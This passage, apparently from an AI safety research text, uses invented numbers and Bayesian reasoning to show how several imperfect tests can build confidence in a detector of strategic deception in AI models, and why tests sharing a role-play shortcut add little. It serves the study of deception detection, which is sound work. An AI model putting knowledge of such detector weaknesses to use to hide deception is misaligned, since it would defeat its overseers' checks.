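Several imperfect tests can together provide some evidence, especially if their weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we think a detector has a 30% chance of being able to catch real strategic deception. If it can, it passes a given proxy test 80% of the time. If it can't, it still passes 40% of the time, because the test contains role-play or some other shortcut. One pass raises our confidence from 30% to 46%, which is not enough to rely on, and one failure lowers it to about 13%. Passing three tests with unrelated weaknesses would raise it to 77%. But if all three tests rely on role-play, a detector that has only learned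 to recognise role-play will pass them all, so the second and third passes should add little to our confidence.
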